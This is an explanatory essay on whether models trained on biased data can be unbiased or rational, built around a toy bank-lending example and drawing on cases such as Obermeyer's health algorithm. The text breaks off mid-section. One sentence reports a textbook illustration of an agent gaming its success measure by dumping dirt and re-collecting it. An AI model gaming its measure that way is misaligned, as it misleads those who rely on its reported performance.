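# Whether models trained on biased data can be unbiased or rational

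## What bias, optimality and rationality mean for a learned model

A learned model is a computer system produced by a procedure that adjusts it until its outputs match a large set of past cases, rather than by someone writing out its rules. Lenders use such models to forecast who will repay, courts use them to forecast who will return for trial, and every modern chatbot is built on one. The past cases come from people and institutions, and they carry the mistakes and prejudices of whoever made or recorded them. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether a model trained on such cases can still be unbiased, optimal or rational, partly because they disagree about what those words mean. "Bias" has at least four technical senses and "rational" at least three, and "optimal" has no meaning until someone specifies what the model is optimal for.

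### Fitting a model to a bank's records

A hypothetical bank has lent to two groups, A and B, and keeps records on 1,000 past borrowers from each. In each group, 800 borrowers repaid. The records for A are correct, but in B, 200 of the 800 who repaid are wrongly recorded as defaulters, so the records show only 600 repayments. The bank does not know about these errors. It trains a model on the records to predict the chance that a new applicant will repay, and it lends to anyone whose predicted chance is 0.7 or higher.

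Real lending models use employment, credit history and other facts about the applicant, as *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes. The bank's model uses only the applicant's group, so the arithmetic involves just one number for A and one for B. Researchers use similar toy cases, such as the one in *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019), which has two groups in which the best available rule would approve the same share of people, and training data that misrepresent one of them.

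To fit the model, the bank supplies its 2,000 examples, each a group letter paired with a recorded outcome (1 for repaid, 0 for defaulted). It also chooses a loss function, a rule that puts a number on how bad a prediction was once the outcome is in. A common choice is the squared gap between the two: a prediction of 0.9 for someone who repaid costs 0.01, and the same prediction for a defaulter costs 0.81. The training procedure then looks for the predictor with the smallest average loss. Hardt and Recht, in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), call the expected loss over a whole population the *risk* of a predictor. In symbols,

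$$R[f] = \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}(f(X), Y)]$$

where $X$ is what the model sees about a case, $Y$ is the outcome and $f$ is the predictor. The optimal predictor is the one with the lowest risk.

With squared loss, the optimal prediction is the conditional mean, as Simeone explains in *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017). This is the average outcome among cases with the same inputs. In group B, 60% of the recorded outcomes are 1 and 40% are 0, so a model that predicts $q$ for everyone in B has an average loss of $0.6(1-q)^2 + 0.4q^2$ against the records. Setting the derivative to zero gives $q = 0.6$. The same calculation for group A gives 0.8.

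| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Past borrowers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Borrowers who repaid | 800 | 800 |
| Repayments in the records | 800 | 600 |
| Model's prediction | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Bank's decision | lend | refuse |

The cut-off of 0.7, by contrast, comes from what the bank stands to gain and lose. Suppose the bank earns €300 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €700 on a default. Lending at a repayment chance of $p$ breaks even when $300p = 700(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.7$. Hardt and Recht prove the general rule, which is to act when the ratio of the two outcomes' probabilities passes a threshold determined by the losses from the possible errors.

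### Optimal on which distribution?

A prediction of 0.6 for group B has an average loss of 0.24 when scored against the bank's records, compared with 0.28 for a prediction of 0.8. When the same predictions are scored against what the borrowers actually did, 0.6 has a loss of 0.20 and 0.8 has a loss of 0.16. The better prediction changes because the distribution, meaning how often each outcome occurs in each group, is different. The model is optimal on the distribution in the bank's records but not on the distribution of real repayments.

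Any claim that a model is optimal is relative to a distribution, even if unstated. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, use separate symbols for the distribution of the training data and the true distribution, because a learner minimises its expected loss on the first and its users care about the second. The two can differ simply because of place or time. Data that represent Boston well may represent Indianapolis badly, and data from Boston thirty years ago may not represent it now. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) also distinguishes an original distribution from a biased version of it, each with its own optimal classifier. Collecting more data does not close such a gap. If the bank's clerks keep making the same mistake, ten thousand more records on B will bring the estimate closer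 to 0.6.

The optimum also depends on the loss function. If the bank had asked only for a yes or no and counted mistakes, the optimal answer for both groups would have been "will repay", since repayers are the majority even in B's faulty records. The optimum depends on what the model can see as well. Hardt and Recht give the example of guessing the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. The best possible rule guesses male for up to eight rings and female for nine or more. This rule is often wrong, because the two sexes have similar numbers of rings, but it is still optimal for a model that sees only the rings.

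Language models, the systems behind chatbots, fit the same description. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the examples are stretches of text and the outcome is the next word or piece of a word. The optimal predictor for that task is good at predicting what people write, which can differ from what is true or fair.

### Three faults in data

Suresh and Guttag tell a story about two engineers. One has built a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more pictures of women and the problem shrinks, because the original data had too few. Her colleague's model for predicting which job candidates are suitable seldom picks women. He collects data on more women too, but nothing changes. His model was trained on human ratings of earlier candidates rather than their actual qualifications, and the new ratings came from the same raters and had the same slant.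 People would describe both as cases of "biased data", but collecting more data on women helped only the smile detector.

The smile detector's makers had sampled the wrong cases. A well-known example of the same problem is ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures. About 45% of the pictures come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and Suresh and Guttag cite work in which a classifier trained on it did worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India. A bank's repayment records also leave out everyone it turned down, because it learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. Outcomes that exist only for the cases an earlier decision-maker selected are called *selective labels*. The invented bank will soon have this problem as well as its existing one, because once it refuses all of B it will record no new outcomes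 for B.

Group B's records have a different fault, *label bias*, which means that the cases are the right ones but their recorded outcomes are wrong in a consistent direction. Jiang and Nachum, in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019), distinguish the true labels from the biased ones that the learner observes. Often nobody has made a clerical error. The recorded quantity is a stand-in for the one that people care about, as when an arrest stands in for a crime, and it is a worse stand-in for some groups than for others. Mitchell and colleagues give an example close to the bank's. Some measures of repayment history count only loans from formal banks. Immigrant communities, at least historically, relied more on informal loans, so these measures understate how much their members have repaid.

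Data can also accurately record an unjust situation. In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500 companies. A search engine that returned pictures of chief executives in that proportion would represent the world correctly, but one can still ask whether it should. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias, and Mitchell and colleagues call it societal bias. Mitchell and colleagues argue that even a perfect measure of crime would be free only of statistical bias. The data would still be biased in a normative sense, because crime rates reflect social conditions and decisions about what counts as a crime. In the bank example, suppose that B's records had been right, and that only 600 of its 1,000 borrowers repaid because employers had long kept people in B in insecure jobs. The prediction of 0.6 would then be correct. An objection to the data would really be an objection to what the employers did,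 and checking the records could not resolve it.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses much the same division and adds the omission of relevant variables. It also argues that whether data contain historical bias depends on a prior assumption about the groups. Someone who assumes that the groups are equal underneath will find plenty of historical bias in data where someone who takes the measured differences between people at face value finds none, because the second person regards those differences as legitimate grounds for unequal outcomes. The faults can also overlap. Arrest records may misstate who committed crimes because the police treat one group more harshly, and the data then contain both an injustice and a measurement error with the same cause.

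### Four senses of bias

*Statistical bias* is a systematic gap between an estimate and the true value. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, contrast it with random error, which may distort any one result but balances out on average. If the bank draws 100 of A's files at random, it may find 77 repayments, or 84, but the average over many draws will settle at 80. For B's files, the average will settle at 60. The missing 20 repayments are bias, and repeating the draw will not remove it.

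*Inductive bias*, the set of assumptions that makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well, is not a defect. Suppose a lender's records cover people earning €20,000, of whom 60% repaid, and people earning €40,000, of whom 80% repaid. An applicant earns €30,000. A learner that draws a straight line between the two points predicts a repayment probability of 0.7, and the applicant gets the loan. A learner that applies each rate to all incomes up to the next recorded one predicts 0.6, and the applicant is refused. Both learners match the records perfectly. Because the records include nobody with an income between the two, a learner with no inductive bias could not make a prediction for this applicant.

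*Social bias* is a systematic and unjustified difference in how groups of people are treated or described. It can exist without any inaccuracy. Hardt and Recht imagine a firm that perfectly forecasts how many hours each applicant will work over the next five years and hires everyone above a certain number. The rule still counts against anyone likely to take the parental leave that the firm offers. US law calls such unjustified indirect harm *disparate impact* and distinguishes it from *disparate treatment*, the deliberate use of group membership against someone.

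*Cognitive bias* is a systematic error of judgement. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstrations in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). In one, they spun a wheel of fortune and asked subjects whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below the number that came up, then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among subjects who saw a 10 and 45% among those who saw a 65. Offering money for accuracy did not reduce this effect, which they named anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman thought the mental shortcuts behind such errors took little effort and usually worked, but erred in a predictable direction when they failed.

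Each of these except inductive bias is a departure from a standard, which may be a true value, a norm of just treatment or a norm of good reasoning. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) defines bias in this general way. A model can meet one standard and miss another, as the hiring firm's forecast does.

### Rational belief, rational choice and bounded rationality

A belief is rational when it fits all the evidence the believer has. Kelly's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Evidence* (2006), treats it as close to a platitude that rational thinkers respect their evidence and change their views as it changes. For example, a person may reasonably believe what a stranger tells them, but may no longer do so after learning that the stranger is a habitual liar. Kelly writes that "being mistaken is not the same as being unreasonable", since evidence can mislead and a belief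 that is rational in this sense can therefore be false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* summarizes the standard theory of rational choice as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". An act's expected utility is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, added together. The bank estimates that an applicant from B has a 0.6 probability of repaying, so lending has an expected value of 0.6 × €300 minus 0.4 × €700, a loss of €100. Refusing the loan is therefore rational given the bank's estimate. With the true repayment rate of 0.8, the expected value would be 0.8 × €300 minus 0.2 × €700, a gain of €100, and the bank should lend.

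Here the model's predicted probability stands in for a belief, and the lending rule for a choice. Whether a model literally believes or chooses anything is a separate question.

Perfect rationality requires more knowledge and computing power than anyone has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the ideal agent of economic theory as having complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to solve whatever optimisation problem results. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed a standard suited to the information and computing power that organisms actually have. *Rationality, bounded* (Simon 2008) uses the term "bounded rationality" for rational choice that allows for limits of both knowledge and computational capacity. The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated why such allowances make sense. Someone who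 must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the ideal theory, which would be a waste if the computation cost more than the prize. Similarly, the bank would need staff time to trace its 400 recorded defaults through old payment slips, and if it has no reason to doubt its clerks, it may do well to spend that time elsewhere.

### Five views of the same model

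The bank's model has the lowest possible error against the records, but its estimate for B is 20 percentage points too low. For every 1,000 applicants from B, the bank turns away 800 who would have repaid and 200 who would not, and gives up €100,000 in profit.

One view is that biased data make a model biased and subjective, because it can only reproduce the judgements of the people who produced the data. Another is that a model is rational if it responds properly to the evidence it was given, even when that evidence is misleading. A third is that a model can be less biased than its data if its makers add correct assumptions or information from elsewhere. Some philosophers say that "unbiased" has meaning only relative to a standard, so the same model can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Others would compare the model with whoever would otherwise make the decision, such as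 a loan officer, and ask which makes fewer and less harmful errors.

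## The view that biased data make a biased and subjective model

Training rewards the bank's model for agreeing with the records, regardless of how they came about. The model therefore predicts 0.6 for group B whether that figure reflects the borrowers' conduct or the clerks' mistakes. People who hold that biased data make a biased model see this as the normal case. In their view, a model fitted to human records reproduces whatever regularity produced them, including prejudice.

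Neither more records from the same clerks nor a more flexible model would correct the error, and the usual test would not reveal it. Engineers normally test a model on records held back from training, but the same clerks wrote those records, so a model that predicted the true 0.8 for B would score worse than the one that predicts 0.6.

### Deleting the group letter

The bank might try to solve the problem by deleting the group letter from its files. Suppose the files also show whether each borrower lives in the North or South district. North is home to 900 of the 1,000 borrowers from A, and South is home to 900 of the 1,000 from B. In both districts, the recorded repayment rate is 80% for A and 60% for B.

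| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers from A | 900 | 100 |
| Borrowers from B | 100 | 900 |
| Repayments in the records | 780 | 620 |
| Model's prediction | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Bank's decision | lend | refuse |

The bank now turns away 90% of applicants from B and 10% of those from A, although 80% of borrowers in each district repaid. The district has become a *proxy*, a feature that carries much of the same information as the deleted one. If the bank deleted the district too, the model would predict 0.7 for everyone, and the bank would lend to them all. But a real lender that deleted everything correlated with group membership would lose most of what it knows about its applicants.

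Even the first letter of a surname can be a proxy for race. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, the philosopher Catherine Stinson (2022) used figures from the 2000 US census to calculate that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people.

When Amazon tried to automate the ranking of job applicants, its models learned proxies for sex. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that a team had built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location. The models learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés that the company had received over ten years, mostly from men, and the tool gave each applicant one to five stars. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for technical jobs favoured men. The models marked down résumés that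 contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally. But the models also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which are more common on male engineers' résumés, and the edits did not guarantee that the models would ignore other signs of an applicant's sex. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

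This famous case is weak evidence about how the bias arose. Dastin relied on five unnamed sources and did not report the size of the penalty or what outcome the models had learned to predict. The models may have copied recruiters' past preferences, or they may only have reflected a mostly male applicant pool. They also often recommended unqualified people, and their results seemed almost random. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

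In a later experiment, *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) removed names, locations and contact details from the résumés in about 10,000 real applications and had nine language models score them. They then compared the share of each racial group that scored above the median. The lowest group's share was 64% to 81% of the highest group's, depending on the model. Proxies for race could explain this gap, but so could real differences in experience between the applicants. The researchers work for Eightfold, whose own hiring model performed best in the comparison.

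### Predicting the wrong thing

Proxies can also enter through the outcome a model learns to predict. In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the law professor Sandra Mayson compares prediction to a mirror. Any forecast assumes that the future will resemble the past, so if an event appears more often in one group's records, an accurate algorithm will predict it more often for that group. The choice of which event to predict therefore matters more than the choice of inputs.

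Mayson's main example is the software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these tools predict arrest instead, because nobody has a full record of who committed which crimes. In 2017 police made arrests for 45.6% of the violent offences known to reporting agencies and 17.6% of property offences. The gap between crime and arrest also varies by race. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it much more often. A model trained on such arrests will overstate the relative risk that a Black defendant will offend.

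Mayson also argues that hiding race from the model can make matters worse. When she was a public defender in New Orleans, police arrested Black men for trivial things so often that three past arrests were a bad sign for a white man but meant little for a Black man. A model that isn't given race has to treat the two records alike, so it overestimates the Black man's risk relative to the white man's. A model that is given race could learn to discount his arrests, but only if the outcome it is learning to predict is sound. If that outcome is another arrest, the policing that filled the Black man's record will also make his next arrest more likely, and a model that is given race may learn to raise his score.

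Mayson distinguishes two situations that her slogan covers. The records may distort the rate at which people in each group commit a crime, or the rates may really differ because of poverty and segregation. Better data could in principle remove the distortion. If the rates really differ, an accurate model will give unequal predictions whatever its makers do to the inputs, and Mayson would instead change how courts respond to risk, for example by offering support where they now detain people.

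The best evidence that a model can inherit bias through its target comes from health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), obtained the inputs, outputs and objective of a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for an extra-care programme. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients were sicker, on average, than white patients with the same score.

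The algorithm did not use race as an input. It was trained to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so the cost predictions understated how sick Black patients were relative to white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the cost gap to worse access to care and to differences in how doctors and patients interact.

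They then trained three new models on the same patients and inputs, changing only the target. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black. The share was 21.0% when the target was avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Because nothing else differed, the change of target must have caused the change in who got priority. A more widely quoted figure from the study, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. It replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally ill at the margin. The simulation used the patients' actual health, which isn't available when a model makes its predictions, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new target can achieve.

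The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing cost with an index of cost and health reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### Marwala's argument that machine rationality is subjective

The bank, the arrest data and the health score each involve a specific bias in specific records. *Relative rationality* (Marwala, 2019) makes a much more general claim, that a machine's rationality is subjective. Tshilidzi Marwala, an engineer who has also argued that machines are more rational than people, defines rational decision-making as the optimal processing of relevant information to achieve a goal. He gives four reasons for his conclusion.

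One is that options can tie. A traveller from Johannesburg to Cairo may find a British Airways flight and a Lufthansa flight that serve his goal equally well. Marwala thinks a machine in this position should choose at random, and he defines machine subjectivity as this sort of choice. Such ties would occur even if every record were correct, and breaking them need not favour anyone. If the bank has money for one more loan and two applicants each have a predicted chance of 0.8, a coin toss treats them equally.

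Marwala also points to conflicting goals. An aircraft designer wants a strong structure and low fuel consumption, and someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. The bank has to make the same kind of decision. Suppose it counts a loss of €200 whenever it refuses someone who would have repaid. Lending and refusing are now equally good when $300p - 700(1-p) = -200p$, which gives a cut-off of about 0.58, so applicants from B get their loans with a prediction of 0.6. The decision changed because the bank changed its priorities, while the data and the model stayed the same. The bank would have to set priorities even with perfect records.

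The argument from complexity is similar. A model's builder has to choose how many inputs and how many adjustable numbers the model should have, and Marwala regards the balance between them as a subjective choice. A forecast of tomorrow's noon temperature, for example, might use the last two days or the last ten. Correct data do not remove this choice, but they constrain it, because the builder can test both versions on days not used to fit either one and keep the version with the smaller error.

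Only the remaining ground concerns biased data, and Marwala gives it one sentence: "training machines using data originating from subjective humans produces subjective machines". He offers no mechanism or experiment to support this claim, and it is false as a general rule. In the temperature forecast, for example, the people who record thermometer readings may be prejudiced, but if they read the scale correctly, their prejudices do not affect the data. Marwala also uses "subjective" in a new sense here. He had defined a subjective machine decision as a choice between options of equal utility, and training on human data does not make options equal in utility.

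Even if machines are subjective, they need not be biased. A designer who prefers fuel economy to strength has made a subjective choice, but that choice does not depart from any true value or norm of fairness. Bias can also arise without anyone's opinion. If a faulty scanner had misread the payment slips from B's branch, the bank would have the same false records and make the same refusals, and any two auditors who fitted a model to those records would agree on 0.6. To show that human data make a model biased, one has to show that the people who made the records erred in a consistent direction, as Obermeyer and colleagues did for cost. Even then, computer scientists have proved that a suitable learner can correct for some kinds of bias in the data.

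### Data or design

Marwala's points about weights and complexity concern the design of a model, and people who study bias disagree about how much bias comes from design. A well-known dispute began in June 2020, when PULSE, a tool that turns blurry photographs into sharp ones, turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the training pictures, which were mainly of white people. In a tweet that The Gradient reproduced, he wrote that if the same system was trained on a dataset from Senegal, "everyone will look African".

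Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's ethical AI team, objected to the idea that bias comes only from data. VentureBeat quoted her as saying in a tutorial that "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math", because it also concerns society. LeCun later said in a thread of 17 tweets that he had not meant to blame data alone for bias in general, only for the bias in PULSE. PULSE's creators agreed with him about their system. According to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, when they trained it on more diverse pictures, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%.

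Stinson defends the stronger claim that an algorithm itself can be biased. She uses "algorithm" to mean a set of rules for a particular task, which is more than bare mathematics but less than a whole system with its users. She also separates where a bias is located from who is to blame for it, since a designer with good intentions can still write a rule that discriminates.

Her simplest example involves no machine learning. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order, and then could not hire teachers fast enough. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. The list of names was accurate, so correcting the data could not have prevented the delay.

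The UK's exam grades that year are a more serious case. Final exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, so the authorities used a model to adjust the grades teachers had given. The model tied each school's grades closely to its past results. If no pupil at a school had ever earned an A*, the top grade, the model could not predict one, however good the pupil. Grades at private schools went up on average, and those at state schools in poor neighbourhoods went down. Stinson blames the model, because the schools' past results were correct and it was reasonable to give them some weight.

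Stinson also objects to the common practice of minimising average error, because the average mostly reflects the majority. She illustrates this with *k-means*, a standard method that sorts data points into a chosen number of clusters by minimising the total squared distance from each point to the centre of its cluster. Suppose that 500 people sit at position 0 on a line, 500 at position 10, and a minority of 10 people at position 30. With two clusters, the total is about 3,900 if the centres are near 0 and 10, but 25,000 if the majority has a centre at 5 and the minority has its own. The method therefore leaves the minority far from any centre, even though every position in the data is correct. A different objective, which Stinson takes from Ghadiri and colleagues, gives each group a cluster.

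These examples refute the claim that all bias comes from faulty data. They are weaker evidence of how much bias comes from design, partly because the boundary between data and design is unclear. Obermeyer and colleagues describe their remedy as changing the data that developers feed to the algorithm, specifically the labels. Stinson would call it a change of design, since she counts YouTube's decision to optimise for viewing time as biased algorithm design. Both descriptions fit, because hospitals had recorded costs correctly and a company chose to treat them as a measure of need.

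### How a model can enlarge a skew

If models were simply mirrors, they would be as skewed as their data and no more. Researchers call it *bias amplification* when a model's outputs differ between groups by more than the training data do. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring of pupils' work, measures it as

$$\text{BiasAmp}(f) = \Delta_{\text{model}} - \Delta_{\text{data}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the gap between two groups in the share of favourable results. In the bank's records the gap is 20 percentage points, and the model's predictions of 0.8 and 0.6 preserve it exactly. But the bank lends to everyone in A and no one in B, a gap of 100 points. The cut-off alone has added 80 points. The same thing can happen whenever a system reports the most likely answer and discards the probability behind it.

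Training can also add to a skew, especially when one group supplies few examples. *BRIDGE the Gap* considers pupils who are still learning English. Because training minimises average error, and these pupils contribute little to the average, the model mostly learns patterns that suit everyone else. It then tends to give too many high scores to other pupils and too few to the learners. Suppose human markers gave high scores to 50% of other pupils and 40% of learners. If the model wrongly raises 8% of the other pupils to a high score and wrongly lowers 5%, the proportion with high scores rises to 53%. If it wrongly raises 4% of the learners and lowers 9%, their proportion falls to 35%, and the gap between the groups grows from 10 percentage points to 18.

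Settings that a user chooses after training also affect how biased a model's output is. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, studied diffusion models, which make pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. They trained models on handwritten digits in which each digit usually had its own background colour, and on faces in which most of the young people were women and most of the old people were men. They then varied the settings used to generate pictures, including the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the output follows the requested category. At low values of the guidance scale, the pictures showed these associations less often than the training data did, and at high values more often. Roos and colleagues suggest that strong guidance pulls each picture towards the average for its category, which resembles the majority.

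They also asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for portraits of a lawyer. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% depending only on the number of steps, so the share of women ranged from about one in 20 to about one in 77. The training data and the trained model were the same throughout.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that studies usually find that language models amplify bias too, and that some of their biases, such as a preference for text written by language models over text written by people, are not in the data. It also describes a feedback loop. In hiring experiments, people who worked with a moderately biased system adopted its racial preferences almost exactly, and such decisions can end up in the data for the next model. On this view, cleaner data would help but would not be enough to make a model unbiased.

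However, a claim that a model amplifies bias requires comparing its output with its training data. Roos and colleagues point out that some studies instead compare a model's pictures with real-world statistics, which does not show whether the model exaggerated its training data or copied them. They cite Seshadri and colleagues, who compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of various occupations with its training pictures and at first found that the model greatly exaggerated gender stereotypes. But the training captions were detailed, whereas the test prompts were short and did not mention gender. When Seshadri and colleagues allowed for that difference, most of the apparent amplification disappeared, though some remained.

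## The view that a model can be rational on misleading evidence

An analyst who had only the bank's records, and no reason to distrust them, would probably also estimate that 60% of borrowers in group B repay. The estimate is 20 percentage points too low, but it is hard to say what the analyst did wrong. Some people judge a trained model the same way. They separate the quality of the evidence from the quality of the model's response to it, and blame the error on the clerks.

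### Rationality without omniscience

Computer scientists often take their definition of rationality from Russell and Norvig's *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of a standard textbook on artificial intelligence. An agent, in their sense, is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a robot or a lending program. A rational agent picks, from the actions open to it, the one with the highest expected score on the measure of its success, given its prior knowledge of its surroundings and everything it has perceived so far.

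This definition does not depend on outcomes. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées. There is no traffic, so he starts to cross, and a cargo door falls off a passing airliner and kills him. He was not irrational to cross, because a rational agent maximises expected performance. A perfect agent would maximise actual performance, but nobody could design one without a way to foresee the future.

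The bank can lend or refuse, it measures success by profit, and it has seen 2,000 records. If it trusts its clerks, it expects to lose €100 on each loan to an applicant from B, so it is rational to refuse. If the clerks made mistakes that the bank had no reason to suspect, refusing might cost it profit, but the decision would still be rational given the evidence it had.

But the bank could have checked its files, whereas a pedestrian can't guard against falling doors. Russell and Norvig also discuss someone who crosses a busy road without looking. Crossing is irrational even though this person has perceived no truck, because the risk is too great and looking first has a higher expected score. They call actions like looking first *information gathering* and treat them as part of rationality. The bank's excuse therefore depends on how likely an error seemed and how much a check would have cost.

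The excuse also depends on how success is measured. A vacuum cleaner scored on how much dirt it picks up can do very well by dumping the dirt and picking it up again. If success means agreement with the records, as it did in training, 0.6 would remain the best answer for B even if the bank found out about the clerks, because the model would still have to match the 200 false entries. The records can be misleading evidence only if the aim is to predict what borrowers actually do.

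In *The limit of artificial intelligence*, Marwala (2018) argues that a decision based on an error cannot be rational. He starts from the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong, and concludes that no decision based on a model is fully rational, since "a wrong premise cannot result in a rational outcome". In his view, the more wrong the model is, the less rational the decision.

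Suppose a second bank has exactly the same 2,000 records, but its entries for B are correct. The two banks would train identical models and make identical decisions. By Marwala's standard, the second bank's decisions would be more rational, although both banks received the same information and did the same thing with it. He seems to be measuring accuracy rather than rationality. Everyone also falls short of his standard, as he accepts when he calls humans "hopelessly irrational agents", so it does not show that biased data pose a special problem.

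### Bounded optimality

Marwala does allow machines bounded rationality in Herbert Simon's sense. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), made a version of this idea precise. A chess program that searches every possible continuation would find the best move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock. Russell and Subramanian therefore proposed to judge whole programs rather than single moves. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that can run on the same machine would do better:

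$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_{i} w_i \, u(p, i)$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of programs that the machine can run, $w_i$ is the probability of environment $i$, and $u(p, i)$ is the value program $p$ achieves there. The bounded-optimal program $p^{*}$ has the highest average value across environments. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that a finite machine can run only a finite number of programs, and that one of them, or a small group, does better than the rest.

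One of the paper's simple cases involves a known deadline. Suppose a machine has three ways to make a decision, with expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take two, five and seven seconds. If the decision is due in six seconds, the bounded-optimal program uses the five-second method. It will miss some answers the seven-second method would have found, but no program could have delivered those in time.

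The bank's model stores only two numbers and would still arrive at 0.6 on a computer a million times faster, so limited computing power does not explain its estimate. Bounded optimality supports the model better because it averages a program's performance over environments. Suppose 100 banks will use the same program, and each has records showing 60% repayment for some group. The records are right at 95 banks and wrong in the same way as B's at the other five. If every bank lends to 1,000 applicants from the group, 95 banks lose €100,000 each and five gain €100,000 each, a total loss of €9 million. A program that trusts the records and refuses the loans avoids that loss, although it makes the wrong decision at the five banks.

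Whether the trained model is bounded-optimal depends on the choice of environments. If the only environment is the invented bank with its real borrowers, the best program lends to everyone in B, so the trained model is not bounded-optimal. A program that lent to every applicant without looking at any records would be. Bounded optimality therefore measures how well a program suits its environment rather than how well it uses evidence.

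### Can a rational believer be biased?

The bank's model might still be biased even if it responded rationally to the records. In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly treats bias as, roughly, a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness, and he counts accuracy as one such norm. People who follow misleading evidence satisfy the norm of fitting their beliefs to the evidence, but they are still biased if those beliefs are systematically inaccurate. A review of the book in Public Discourse (2023) noted that Kelly's account allows for biases that are neither immoral nor irrational.

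One critic of the book replies that following misleading evidence is not bias. People once believed that the sun circled the earth because their evidence supported it. They were consistently wrong, but it would be strange to call them biased. Someone who spent their whole life in a perfect simulation would also have many false beliefs without being biased. The critic explains that truth is the goal of belief, but the norm believers must satisfy is to pursue that goal responsibly by following the evidence. Philosophers who think this way are called *internalists*, because they hold that whether a belief is justified depends on what is available from the believer's own perspective. An internalist can accept that the clerks' records are biased and the model's prediction is false, and still deny that the model is biased.

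The example of the sun is persuasive partly because the mistake did not favour anyone. The bank's mistake harms one of two groups that repay equally often, and Kelly regards a failure to treat like cases alike as typical of bias. But whether A and B are alike depends on whether one compares their conduct, which is the same, or their records, which differ. A model given only the records makes different predictions for different records, so an appeal to equal treatment does not settle the dispute.

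The two answers would lead an auditor to treat the two banks, with their identical records and models, differently. If Kelly is right, only one model is biased, and the auditor can't tell which by inspecting the code, the training or the data. The auditor needs independent facts about who repaid. If the critic is right, the auditor can clear both models by checking that the training used the records properly, even though the first bank refuses 800 creditworthy people from B in every 1,000. Kelly's usage is more helpful for deciding whether to rely on a model, and the critic's for deciding whether its training procedure needs repair.

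Kelly has since defended his account in *In Defense of Bias* (2025), where he replies to Gabbrielle Johnson, among others. Johnson connects bias with *underdetermination*, which occurs when the evidence fits more than one conclusion. Kelly argues that many standard cases of bias do not involve underdetermination. The bank's case does, because its records fit at least two quite different conclusions about group B.

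### Evidence about the source

The most serious objection to calling the model rational is that a rational agent also considers where its information came from. Someone who knows that a stranger lies gives less weight to what the stranger says, and a rational agent should scrutinize records in the same way.

Imagine an agent that gives equal credence, meaning equal probability, to two hypotheses about the bank:

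- $H_1$: borrowers in B repay at 60%, and the records are right.
- $H_2$: borrowers in B repay at 80%, and the clerks recorded a quarter of the repayments as defaults.

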